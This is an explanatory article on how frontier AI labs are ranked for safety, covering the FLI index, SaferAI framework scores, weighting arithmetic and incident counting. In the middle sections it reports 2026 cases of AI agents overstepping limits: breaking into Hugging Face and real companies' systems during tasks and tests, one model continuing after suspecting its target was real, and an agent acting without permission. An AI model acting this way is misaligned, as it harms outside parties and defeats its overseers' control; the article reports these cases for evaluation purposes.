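# Ranking frontier AI labs on overall safety: definitions, weights and ways of deciding

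## Background: what a safety ranking of AI companies consists of

A safety ranking of AI companies is an attempt to determine which frontier lab is the safest. Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A few nonprofit organisations, university teams and individuals publish relevant scores. The broadest current one is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies and comes out twice a year. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It wants to make companies' safety practices visible and comparable, so that concern for their reputations pushes them towards higher standards.

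People want a safety ranking for different reasons. A business buying AI services has to choose a supplier, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treats the FLI grades as a matter of vendor governance but warns that they do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. An engineer with two job offers may prefer the employer that takes the risks more seriously. Employers have some reason to care about this, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Regulators need comparisons for their work. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to managing risk, and sets fines of up to $1 million for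 companies that violate what they published. Forecasters have the narrowest need, because a question such as "Which lab will be the safest at the end of the year?" pays out on a single company, which somebody has to name.

Anthropic came first in FLI's Summer 2026 edition, published in July. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, soon described Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world, citing independent experts. Those experts had graded nine companies on the evidence for 37 items, from rewards for reporting model flaws to whistleblowing policies. Whether good grades on those items make a company the "safest" depends largely on choices FLI made before the experts began grading.

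### What the scorers look at

Four subjects come up again and again in these scorings: safety frameworks, evaluations, security and transparency.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Most are built around if-then rules. For example, a company might commit that if tests show a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, it will hold the model back until its filters reliably block such requests. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found capability thresholds in every one it studied. As a model nears a threshold, the company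 is committed to guarding it more closely against theft and adding protections to the released product.

Such a rule works only if somebody checks whether a model has reached the threshold. Dangerous-capability evaluations do this by testing whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in biology or cyber operations. A lab, or an outside tester it invites, might have a model try to break into a practice computer network. Some labs also run human uplift trials, controlled experiments that measure how much a model adds to people's ability to do harm. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out that if testing falls behind, models able to hack companies or help with bioweapons could reach the public before anyone knows what they can do. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model where they once got weeks.

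In these scorings, security mostly means protecting a model's weights from theft by outsiders or insiders. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief with a copy can run the model without the company's controls. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divide security into three checks: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its model weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it.

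Security is different from safeguards, the refusals and filters that stop people from misusing a model that a company has released, and a lab can be good at one and poor at the other. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difference with an extremist who wants a model's help with a bioweapon. The extremist could ask the model through the company's own service, where safeguards apply, or steal the model's parameters, which only security can prevent.

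The last subject is transparency, meaning how much a company tells outsiders. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives the example of a law firm that uses AI to summarise contracts and needs to know how the supplier stores its documents. A personnel department that tries out a model on job applications similarly needs to know how the supplier checks for bias. Exame adds that a transparency score measures disclosure, not the quality of the model. Outsiders also depend on transparency to score all the other subjects, so a lab that publishes nothing about its tests will tend to get low marks for testing, whatever its staff do privately.

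### From a definition to an order

To turn these subjects into a ranking, a scorer has to define safety, choose indicators, gather evidence, score it, set weights, combine the scores and put the companies in order. For example, suppose somebody wants to compare two fictional labs, Alder and Birch.

The scorer first decides what "safe" means, and settles on "unlikely to let its models contribute to a catastrophe". This definition excludes some real failings, such as a chatbot mishandling customers' private data. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) considers user privacy, watermarking and military contracts as well as catastrophic risk. Disputes over a ranking often start with the definition. Mistral, a French company that releases its models' parameters for download, objected to the FLI index in a statement to Axios, reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities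 grow*. It argued that the approach penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls that their own setting requires. Better evidence about Mistral would not settle the argument, because the parties disagree about whether controls that a customer might add should count towards the developer's safety.

Next, the scorer chooses indicators, the individual items on which to judge a company, such as whether it publishes a whistleblowing policy. Our scorer uses just three: the quality of the safety framework, the quality of the evaluations, and model-weight security. Real scorings have many more and usually group them by subject into domains. FLI has six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit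 SaferAI, assess only safety frameworks but apply 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The scorer then reads whatever Alder and Birch have made public up to a fixed date, the evidence cut-off. For FLI's Summer 2026 edition, the cut-off was 3 June 2026. Rankings differ in what they count as evidence. FLI uses company documents, research papers, benchmark results, press reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Wang and colleagues count only what a company has deliberately published about itself, which excludes journalism, leaks and outside analysis. They argue that this is fairer because each company controls its own score, but it also means that an embarrassing newspaper investigation has no effect on the score.

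Our scorer then turns the evidence into numbers, marking each indicator from 0 to 10. Wang and colleagues use only 0 and 1, Stelling and colleagues use seven levels between 0% and 100%, and FLI's reviewers give letter grades, which the institute converts to numbers. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a zero means that the search did not find sufficient public documentation, so a company can get a zero either because it does nothing or because it doesn't disclose what it does.

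Alder gets 9 for its framework, 7 for its evaluations and 2 for security. Birch gets 5, 6 and 6. To turn three marks into one, the scorer gives each indicator a weight, its share of the total (no relation to a model's weights), and takes the weighted average:

$$\text{composite score} = \frac{w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3}{w_1 + w_2 + w_3}$$

where each $x$ is a mark and each $w$ says how heavily that mark counts. With equal weights, Alder's composite score is (9 + 7 + 2) / 3 = 6.00 and Birch's is (5 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 5.67. Now let security count double. Alder has (9 + 7 + 4) / 4 = 5.00 and Birch has (5 + 6 + 12) / 4 = 5.75.

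| Lab | Framework | Evaluations | Security | Composite, equal weights | Composite, security doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9 | 7 | 2 | 6.00 (first) | 5.00 (second) |
| Birch | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.67 (second) | 5.75 (first) |

The labs have swapped places because the method changed, although neither lab has done anything different. This is called a rank reversal. An increase smaller than doubling security's weight can also cause it. If the framework and the evaluations split the remaining weight equally, the two labs tie when security has 5/13 of the total, about 38%, compared with 33% under equal weights. A scorer who thought security deserved 40% would therefore rank a different lab first than one who thought it deserved a third, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that either of them was wrong.

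Uncertain evidence can matter even more than the weights. Suppose that Alder protects its parameters as well as Birch does but has published almost nothing about it, and that its security score should be 6 instead of 2. Alder would then lead under both sets of weights, by 7.33 to 5.67 and by 7.00 to 5.75. It would match Birch on security and beat it on the other two indicators. One company dominates another when it scores at least as well on every indicator and better on at least one, as Alder would here. The dominant company leads or ties under any weights that aren't negative.

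Published scorings also use weights. Stelling and colleagues weight their criteria by how important they judge each to be for managing risk, then count their four dimensions equally. FLI takes a plain average of its six domains, which amounts to giving them equal weights. Governance, with four indicators, therefore has as much influence on the overall grade as information sharing, with ten.

Putting the companies in order is the easiest step, but it discards the size of the gaps between them. In the table, a third of a point on a ten-point scale separates first from second, and a reader who sees only the order cannot tell that lead from one of five points.

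### The main published scorings

Besides FLI's index and SaferAI's framework ratings, three other scorings come up often. On the website AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025), who writes that he worries about AI causing an existential catastrophe, records what companies are doing about safety. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the present version, he says he has mixed feelings about the numbers and describes the site as mostly a collection of information, though he thinks the numbers are better than any substitute he knows of. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) present in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, grew out of work at Stanford and covers what companies disclose about their most prominent models, from training data to effects after release. Wang and colleagues scored companies against eight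 voluntary commitments that the White House had secured from them from July 2023 onwards. Those commitments are separate from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. That accord calls for companies to have an external party assess their safety practices, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

| Scoring | Publisher | Object scored | Companies | Indicators | Latest edition |
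|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Safety practices in six domains | 9 | 37 | Summer 2026 |
| Framework ratings | SaferAI | Published safety frameworks | 12 (Stelling and colleagues) | 65 (Stelling and colleagues) | Ratings updated July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Actions to avert catastrophic risk | 7 | Criteria grouped in categories | Updated September 2025 |
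| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers at Stanford and other universities | Disclosure about flagship models | 13 | Scored out of 100 | 2025 (third edition) |
| White House commitments study | Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of kept commitments | 16 | 30 | 2025, evidence to December 2024 |

Anthropic came first in FLI's index and in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. These two results are not fully independent, because FLI took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, though FLI's own reviewers did the grading. OpenAI came first in the White House study. IBM, which neither FLI nor SaferAI scored, came first in the transparency index by Wan and colleagues.

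## What it could mean for a lab to be the safest

The published scorings have different winners partly because they measure different things, and "safest" has more meanings than they cover. One person may call a lab safe because its staff take many precautions, and another because its models have rarely hurt anyone. Both uses of the word are valid, but they can put different labs first.

### Careful practice and good outcomes

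The Future of Life Institute grades companies on both care and results. Its risk assessment domain covers the tests companies run. Its current harms domain mostly covers outcomes, such as models' scores on safety benchmarks and publicly known serious incidents, but it also includes some practices, such as watermarking.

Meta's rank depends heavily on which of these counts. It came fourth overall, ahead of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, partly because it has published a safety framework and they have not. For current harms, however, Meta got a D- and the other two got a C-. On that domain alone, Meta would tie with DeepSeek for sixth place. One reviewer cited a New Mexico case in which a jury found that Meta had endangered children, resulting in $375 million in penalties. Meta had tried to keep any mention of AI chatbots out of that trial, so it is debatable how relevant the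 verdict is to Meta's record as an AI developer.

Outcomes are weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare. No lab has yet caused a catastrophe that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, so all labs tie on that measure. Suppose one lab has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe and another has a 5% chance. The first has a 97% chance of getting through three years without one (0.99³), and the second has an 86% chance (0.95³). Three years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.13 times as likely for the safer lab, even though the other is five times as dangerous.

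That is a good reason to look at practices instead, but a company can have good policies and ignore them. FLI's reviewers thought the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies.

### The 2026 incidents as evidence

Smaller failures happen more often than catastrophes, and in 2026 there were several in which AI agents got into outside computer systems. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) In the most serious, between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside the company three days later, on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.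 It published two incident reports on 20 and 21 July, one of them about the attack. *V&V takes on OpenAI’s long-horizon incidents*, a post by an engineer who spent decades checking chips and self-driving cars for faults, describes both as unusually candid.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about another episode. In early September, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not told the public. OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

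More incidents happened in tests run by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for AI companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during one of these tests, and that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been involved in similar breaches. Irregular notified the labs in late July. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported that month. Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

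| Lab | When it happened | Who made it public | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July, then 20–21 July |
| OpenAI (German wiki) | Spring | Outside researchers | 4 September |
| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic | 30 July |
| Meta | Months before disclosure | Meta | By mid-September |
| Google | May | Google, after a newspaper's questions | 18 September |

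All of this came out after FLI's cut-off of 3 June, so none of it affected the grades. Some of the breaches had already happened by then, so the next edition could lower a company's grade for something it did before the last one appeared.

The lab with the fewest known incidents isn't necessarily the safest, because labs that look for incidents and disclose them would have higher counts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that no industry-wide framework sets explicit standards for disclosure, and labs have chosen different standards. Google argued that its breaches did not warrant disclosure because they caused no harm, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Two days before Google's confirmation, OpenAI had adopted a policy under which an incident can qualify for disclosure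 without causing any harm, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* explains. The same harmless break-in could therefore raise OpenAI's count but not Google's.

A count also ignores how many chances each lab's agents had to go wrong. Safety statisticians call this exposure. Airlines, for example, have accident rates per million flights, because an airline that flies ten times as often will tend to have more accidents even if each flight is equally safe. For AI labs, the number of incidents that reach the public depends on four things:

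$$\text{reported incidents} = E \times r \times d \times p$$

Here $E$ is exposure, such as the number of hours a lab runs its agents; $r$ is the number of incidents per hour; $d$ is the share of incidents the lab detects; and $p$ is the share of detected incidents it publishes.

Suppose that Alder, one of the two fictional labs from earlier, runs its agents for 2 million hours and has 5 incidents per million hours, or 10 in all. It detects 8 and publishes all 8. Birch runs its agents for half a million hours and has 12 incidents per million hours, or 6 in all. It detects 3 and publishes 1. By the raw count of published incidents, Birch looks eight times as safe. Dividing by agent hours gives 4 published incidents per million hours for Alder and 2 for Birch, so Birch still looks twice as safe. But Birch's true rate is more than double Alder's, and calculating it from the published counts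 also requires knowing what share of incidents each lab detects and what share of those it publishes.

Outsiders do not have those figures for the real labs. According to CNA, OpenAI has warned that its published cases are not evidence of how often its models misbehave. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes. If so, the few in the table are a tiny and probably unrepresentative sample.

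Even the unit of exposure is hard to choose, because an hour of hacking tests is far more likely to end in a break-in than an hour of spreadsheet work. The breaches at Irregular happened in dangerous-capability evaluations, which scorers reward labs for running. A lab that skipped those evaluations would have avoided the incidents but learned less about its models.

For these reasons, the incidents are better evidence of how labs respond to failures than of which lab fails least. FLI's indicator for major incidents takes a company's response into account, and reviewers credited Alibaba for dealing properly with an agent that had acted without permission during training. If reviewers treat the 2026 breaches the same way, a company that reported promptly could score higher than one with fewer recorded incidents.

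### The company or its models

A safe company is also different from a safe model. According to Anews, Google said that its model ended each intrusion after realising that the systems were real. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 continued after suspecting that it had reached a real company, while OpenAI's model believed that its target was part of the simulation. By that account, Google's model behaved best of the three. Google would therefore rank ahead of Anthropic on its model's behaviour in these episodes but behind it on openness, because it disclosed its intrusions about seven weeks later than Anthropic did.

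Ranking the models on a few episodes would be unwise, especially when part of the evidence is a company's description of its own product. Controlled comparisons also have problems. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic found concerning behaviour in simulated tests of every model from both developers, but chose to give broad impressions instead of precise numerical comparisons. It had more access to and experience with its own models, and it could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Outsiders have less access than Anthropic did, so they should be even more reluctant to put numbers on the difference.

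A company also has models that the public never sees. FLI found that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and that some of this testing finished only after staff were already using the model widely. OpenAI's customers could have received a well-tested model even though the company had taken risks by using it internally before the testing was finished.

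Whether the safety of a lab's models or of the company itself matters more depends on who is asking. A hospital choosing a chatbot mainly needs to know how it will behave with patients. A regulator worried about stolen model parameters or about AI agents acting without control inside a lab has more reason to look at the company.

### Present harms or catastrophic risk

Some people use "safe" to mean that a lab's products do not hurt users today. Others are thinking of engineered pandemics or of losing control of AI altogether. FLI's domains allow a rough comparison of the two, because current harms is mostly about the first, while the safety frameworks and risk assessment domains are mostly about preventing severe harm from frontier models. The companies in the middle of its table change places:

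| Company | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |

xAI comes last of these four for current harms, after reports that its Grok model had produced sexualised images of real people, including minors. In the other two domains it beats both Chinese companies, because it has at least published a framework and some evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

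FLI's reviewers disagreed with the emphasis on catastrophic dangers. One called the prevailing focus in risk assessment "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)", and the institute's incident record includes several lawsuits over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. But people who put catastrophe first can argue that even a small chance of millions of deaths outweighs harms on today's scale. Better measurements would not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about how much to care about large but uncertain harms.

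The two kinds of safety may still be connected. A company that cannot stop its image generator from making fake nudes of teenagers might well struggle to stop a future model from helping a terrorist. But different teams often handle these problems with different tools, so doing well on one is only modest evidence of doing well on the other.

### Care taken or total risk added

Mistral came last in FLI's index, with 0.33 points out of 4.3. It had no published safety framework, and reviewers found that it consistently played down frontier risk. Yet its models are generally less capable than the leaders', and a model that cannot help much with making a bioweapon adds little risk of one, even if its developer is careless. Anthropic came first, and the index's introduction describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

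A simple model separates the care that a lab takes from the risk that it adds:

$$\text{risk added} = \text{harm the model could enable} \times \text{chance that precautions fail}$$

Suppose Alder's model could enable 100 units of harm and its precautions have a 2% chance of failing, so it adds 2 units of expected harm. Birch's model could enable only 10 units, but its precautions have a 10% chance of failing, so it adds 1 unit. A scorer who wanted to reward care would put Alder first, but one who wanted to measure danger to the world would choose Birch. FLI is closer to rewarding care, because its reviewers apply the same absolute standards to every company, with no allowance for a weaker model.

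It is uncertain whether this helps Mistral, because Mistral lets anyone download its models' parameters. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer cannot recall it. If Birch did the same and its chance of failure rose to nearly 100%, its total would rise to nearly 10 units, five times Alder's. For the totals to match, Birch would then have to be about fifty times less capable of enabling harm than Alder, rather than ten times. A fair estimate would also subtract the harm people could have done anyway with other companies' downloadable models. Mistral told Axios that a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on it. Someone who fears concentrated power more than misuse might therefore rank Mistral higher for releasing its models openly.

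The same reasoning makes it awkward to call any frontier lab the safest. A company that stopped training powerful models would add less risk than any of the nine in the index. It would also drop out of the index, because FLI mainly includes companies that have built the most capable models or are still trying to.

### A lab's effect on other labs

A lab can also make the world safer or more dangerous by influencing what others do. It can publish research that rivals use to protect their own models. It can also release a powerful model early, pressuring rivals to cut their testing short, or lobby against a law that would bind the whole industry.

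These effects do not always match a lab's own conduct. FLI's reviewers judged Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed of those they saw, but one of them thought the company's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Several described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself. The reviewers rated Anthropic's engagement with policymakers as generally positive. They found OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile to regulation, and criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53.

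FLI scores some of this. One of its ten information-sharing indicators covers policy engagement, and two of its four existential-safety indicators cover publishing safety research and supporting outside researchers. None of the 37 indicators measures how much a company's releases push its competitors to move faster.

It would be difficult to rank labs by whether their existence makes the world safer, because that depends on what would have happened without them. Defenders of a careful lab at the frontier can say that less careful companies would build the same models anyway, and that its presence gives it influence over industry norms and laws. Critics can say that another strong competitor speeds everybody up. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have expressed support for the option of a pause, but FLI notes that every such call depends on other companies stopping at the same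 time. That condition is consistent with both views, since a lab might set it because stopping alone would achieve nothing, or because it does not want to stop.

If the critics are right, the lab with the best internal precautions could be among the worst for safety overall, so using this meaning could change a company's rank more than using any of the others. Outsiders also have the least evidence for judging labs by it.

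### Whether an overall order has to exist

Someone who thinks all these meanings matter may still want to know which lab is safest "all things considered". Asking this assumes that the considerations combine into a single ranking, and some philosophers deny that they always do.

Two labs are incomparable in safety if neither is safer than the other and they are not equally safe. This might happen if, say, one lab is very careful with its own models but fights every regulation, while another is careless with its own models but freely shares research that protects everyone.

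The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), uses what philosophers call the small-improvement argument to show that "better, worse or equal" does not cover every case. Suppose that a well-informed judge compares Alder, which has the better precautions, with Birch, which has the better record on present harms, and cannot call either safer overall. Perhaps they are equally safe. But now Alder pays for one more outside review of its tests. Writing $A$ for Alder before the review, $A^+$ for Alder after it, $B$ for Birch and $\succ$ for "is safer than", the argument runs:

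1. Neither $A \succ B$ nor $B \succ A$.
2. $A^+ \succ A$, because the review helps a little.
3. It is not the case that $A^+ \succ B$, because one review does not settle such a close and many-sided comparison.
4. If $A$ and $B$ were equally safe, anything safer than $A$ would be safer than $B$, so $A^+ \succ B$ would follow from step 2.

Step 1 ruled out either Alder or Birch being safer than the other, and steps 3 and 4 together show that they were not equally safe. If they had been, even a small safety improvement at one lab would have made it the safer of the two.

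Chang thinks that such pairs are comparable because they can be "on a par", a fourth way in which two things can compare. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a sculptor with almost no talent, and we can imagine that sculptor improving in tiny steps until he equals Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that any one step could make him and Mozart incomparable, so she infers that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. In the same way, Birch would be clearly safer than a version of Alder without any precautions, and we can imagine restoring Alder's precautions one at a time. Critics reply that reasoning by tiny steps is notoriously unreliable, since taking one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but taking them all does.

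Other philosophers accept the judge's hesitation but explain it differently. John Broome argues that comparative words can be vague, so it may be indeterminate whether Alder is safer than Birch, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. The judge may also just not know which lab is safer. That explanation is strong for AI labs, because so much of the evidence is private. FLI says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their models' parameters, since they rarely disclose it. One more review matters little next to an unknown that large, so a judge could reasonably hesitate over step 3 even if one lab really was safer.

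How plausible parity is depends on what "safest" means. If it means being the least likely to contribute to a catastrophe, and each lab has a definite probability of doing so, then an order exists even if nobody knows it. Parity is more plausible if "safest" means safest all things considered, because that judgment requires weighing a suicide today against a slightly higher chance of disaster in ten years, and there is no agreement on how much weight to give each.

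A partial ordering ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. To work with such orderings, the economist Amartya Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which no other option beats (*Maximization and the Act of Choice*, 1997). A maximal option is also optimal when every pair is ranked, but when some pairs are unranked, several options can be maximal and none optimal.

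The grades for Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba and xAI illustrate this. Suppose that one company counts as safer than another only if it dominates the other across the three domains. Meta is then safer than xAI. Meta can't be ranked against Z.ai or Alibaba, which have identical grades, because they do better on current harms and Meta does better in the other two domains. None of the four is safer than Meta, Z.ai or Alibaba, so there is no single safest company, but xAI can be ruled out.

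People still have to choose. A business needs a supplier, and an engineer with two job offers must accept one or lose both. Sen argues that they should choose, and that they don't need a best option to do so. He discusses the old story of a donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot work out which is better, even though either would have been better than starving. Similarly, a business can reasonably choose among the unbeaten labs on price, perhaps after excluding any that fall below some minimum standard.

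A business can choose between two labs without having ranked them on safety. If it tosses a coin between Alder and Birch, it learns nothing about their safety. If it would still be content to toss the coin after Alder's extra review, it did not regard them as exactly equal either. Economists sometimes infer from a choice that the chooser thought the chosen option at least as good as the others. That inference would bring back the complete order, because it treats everybody who picks a lab as having ranked it.

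Repeated choices raise a more practical worry. A business might start with the improved Alder, switch to Birch, and later return to Alder after it has dropped its extra review. Each switch looks reasonable because the new supplier is no worse than the one it replaces, but the business ends up with a supplier that is definitely less safe than the one it began with. It can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing any supplier worse than one it gave up.

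A forecasting question has to pay out on only one company, even if three are unbeaten. People who bet on it would not be satisfied with a coin toss, so the question's writer has to say in advance how to pick the winner.

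## Scoring safety frameworks and safety evaluations

Ranking labs on overall safety requires first scoring them in each area. Safety frameworks are the easiest area to score, because companies publish them and anyone can check a score against the text. In the most detailed attempt, from SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies. Even so, turning a policy document into a percentage took a lot of judgement.

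### From policy text to a percentage

SaferAI's 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a company works out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and what thresholds it has set. Risk treatment covers protections such as security and filters. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who can challenge them.

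The scorers read only the frameworks. In its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI also counted research papers and other public documents. Stelling and colleagues stopped counting these partly because some companies publish far more than others and because a paper may describe something that a company tried once and gave up. Anthropic, for example, wrote in 2022 about open-ended testing for unknown dangers. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, outsiders can't tell whether it continues.

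For each criterion, a company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. It gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the two ends because Stelling and colleagues thought that telling a bare mention from no mention took more precision than telling two middling policies apart.

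One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores (65 criteria for each of 12 companies), checking that the reasoning was sound and the scoring consistent between companies. SaferAI published its reasoning for each score alongside quotations from the company's framework, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see which passage it is based on.

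To score well on the criterion for pausing, for example, a company has to commit to stopping development or deployment whenever it cannot show that its protections meet the required level. It also has to explain how it would stop before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a released model. The scorers looked for passages on these points and chose the scoring level that fitted best. No company got more than 50% on this criterion.

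| Company | Its commitment on pausing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will pause training of more capable models and may withdraw a released model as a last resort, but uses weaker language about deployment | 50% |
| OpenAI | Will "halt further development" at critical capability levels, with nothing about withdrawing a released model | 50% |
| Meta | Will stop development if protections fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat | 50% |
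| xAI | "May temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" | 50% |
| Amazon | Will not deploy a model until it has added appropriate safeguards | 25% |

Pausing has 20% of the weight in its group of criteria, the group has 65% of its dimension, and the dimension has 25% of the total. The criterion has 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 3.25% of the total weight, so Anthropic's half marks account for about 1.6 points of its overall score of 34%. OpenAI scored 33%, so Anthropic would probably have come second if it had got no marks for pausing, though this is not certain because the published scores are rounded. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause.

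SaferAI gives lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". One purpose of a framework is to let outsiders scrutinise a company's plans before a danger arrives, and a company that writes only about what it may do hasn't committed to a plan. xAI weakened its commitments during the study. In February 2025 it committed to having outside teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. By August it had dropped the outside testing and wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement. SaferAI lowered its marks on several criteria as a result.

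This rule is hard to apply evenly, though. xAI's pausing commitment also depends on the word "may", yet it scored 50%, the same as Meta's firmer commitment.

### What the percentages leave out

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they take each framework at face value and score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A careful company that writes little about its practices therefore scores lower than one that promises a lot and does little. A company could also score well for having capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for promising outside audits and then hiring auditors without the expertise to find anything.

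Companies with weaker models may benefit most from this. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capabilities got the best score. Naver, a South Korean internet company, got 90% for promising to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. The researchers suggest one possible reason, which is that companies behind the frontier are under less pressure to carry out what they write and so can more easily make ambitious promises.

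SaferAI took its standards from industries with decades of practice in managing risk, and a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would still score only 54%. Anthropic's 34% is therefore far below what SaferAI would like, but only 20 points below the best score that any combination of current frameworks could achieve.

Careful readers can also disagree about what a framework contains. METR has listed which elements each framework from the same 12 companies includes. METR and SaferAI agree, however, on which frameworks cover drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. The seven companies on METR's list are the same seven that SaferAI scored above 0%.

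METR and SaferAI disagree about which companies' frameworks cover how often they will test. METR lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, but SaferAI gave those three 0%. Amazon commits to testing on an "ongoing basis" and before major updates. SaferAI gave it 0% because it named no interval, even though 0% on SaferAI's scale means that a company does not mention the subject. METR's list of companies that cover pausing includes Google DeepMind but not xAI, while SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 10% and xAI 50% on pausing. Some of these differences may come from reading different versions of the frameworks, but a company's score also depends partly on who reads its policy.

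An earlier scheme, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers some of what SaferAI leaves out. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete. Two of the criteria, credibility and robustness, concern whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it. Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can check.

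Whether a company will comply is closer to what most people want to know, but graders can't tell that from a document alone. Alaga and colleagues suggested three grading methods. Independent researchers could fill in a survey, or they could take part in a Delphi study, in which graders mark separately, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their marks. Alternatively, an auditor could grade the company after seeing confidential information and talking to key staff. Only the audit would give graders much direct evidence of what a company does. The paper included sample grades for imaginary frameworks but none for real ones. It didn't weight the seven criteria, although Alaga and colleagues doubted that the criteria were equally important.

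### Promises and conduct

xAI shows why compliance matters. It shares the top score of 75% from SaferAI for committing to tell the public about its risks. Yet it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports a model's test results, despite having committed to share such results. xAI had also included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. Grok 4's performance on cyber tests exceeded them, and in August xAI published a final version without them.

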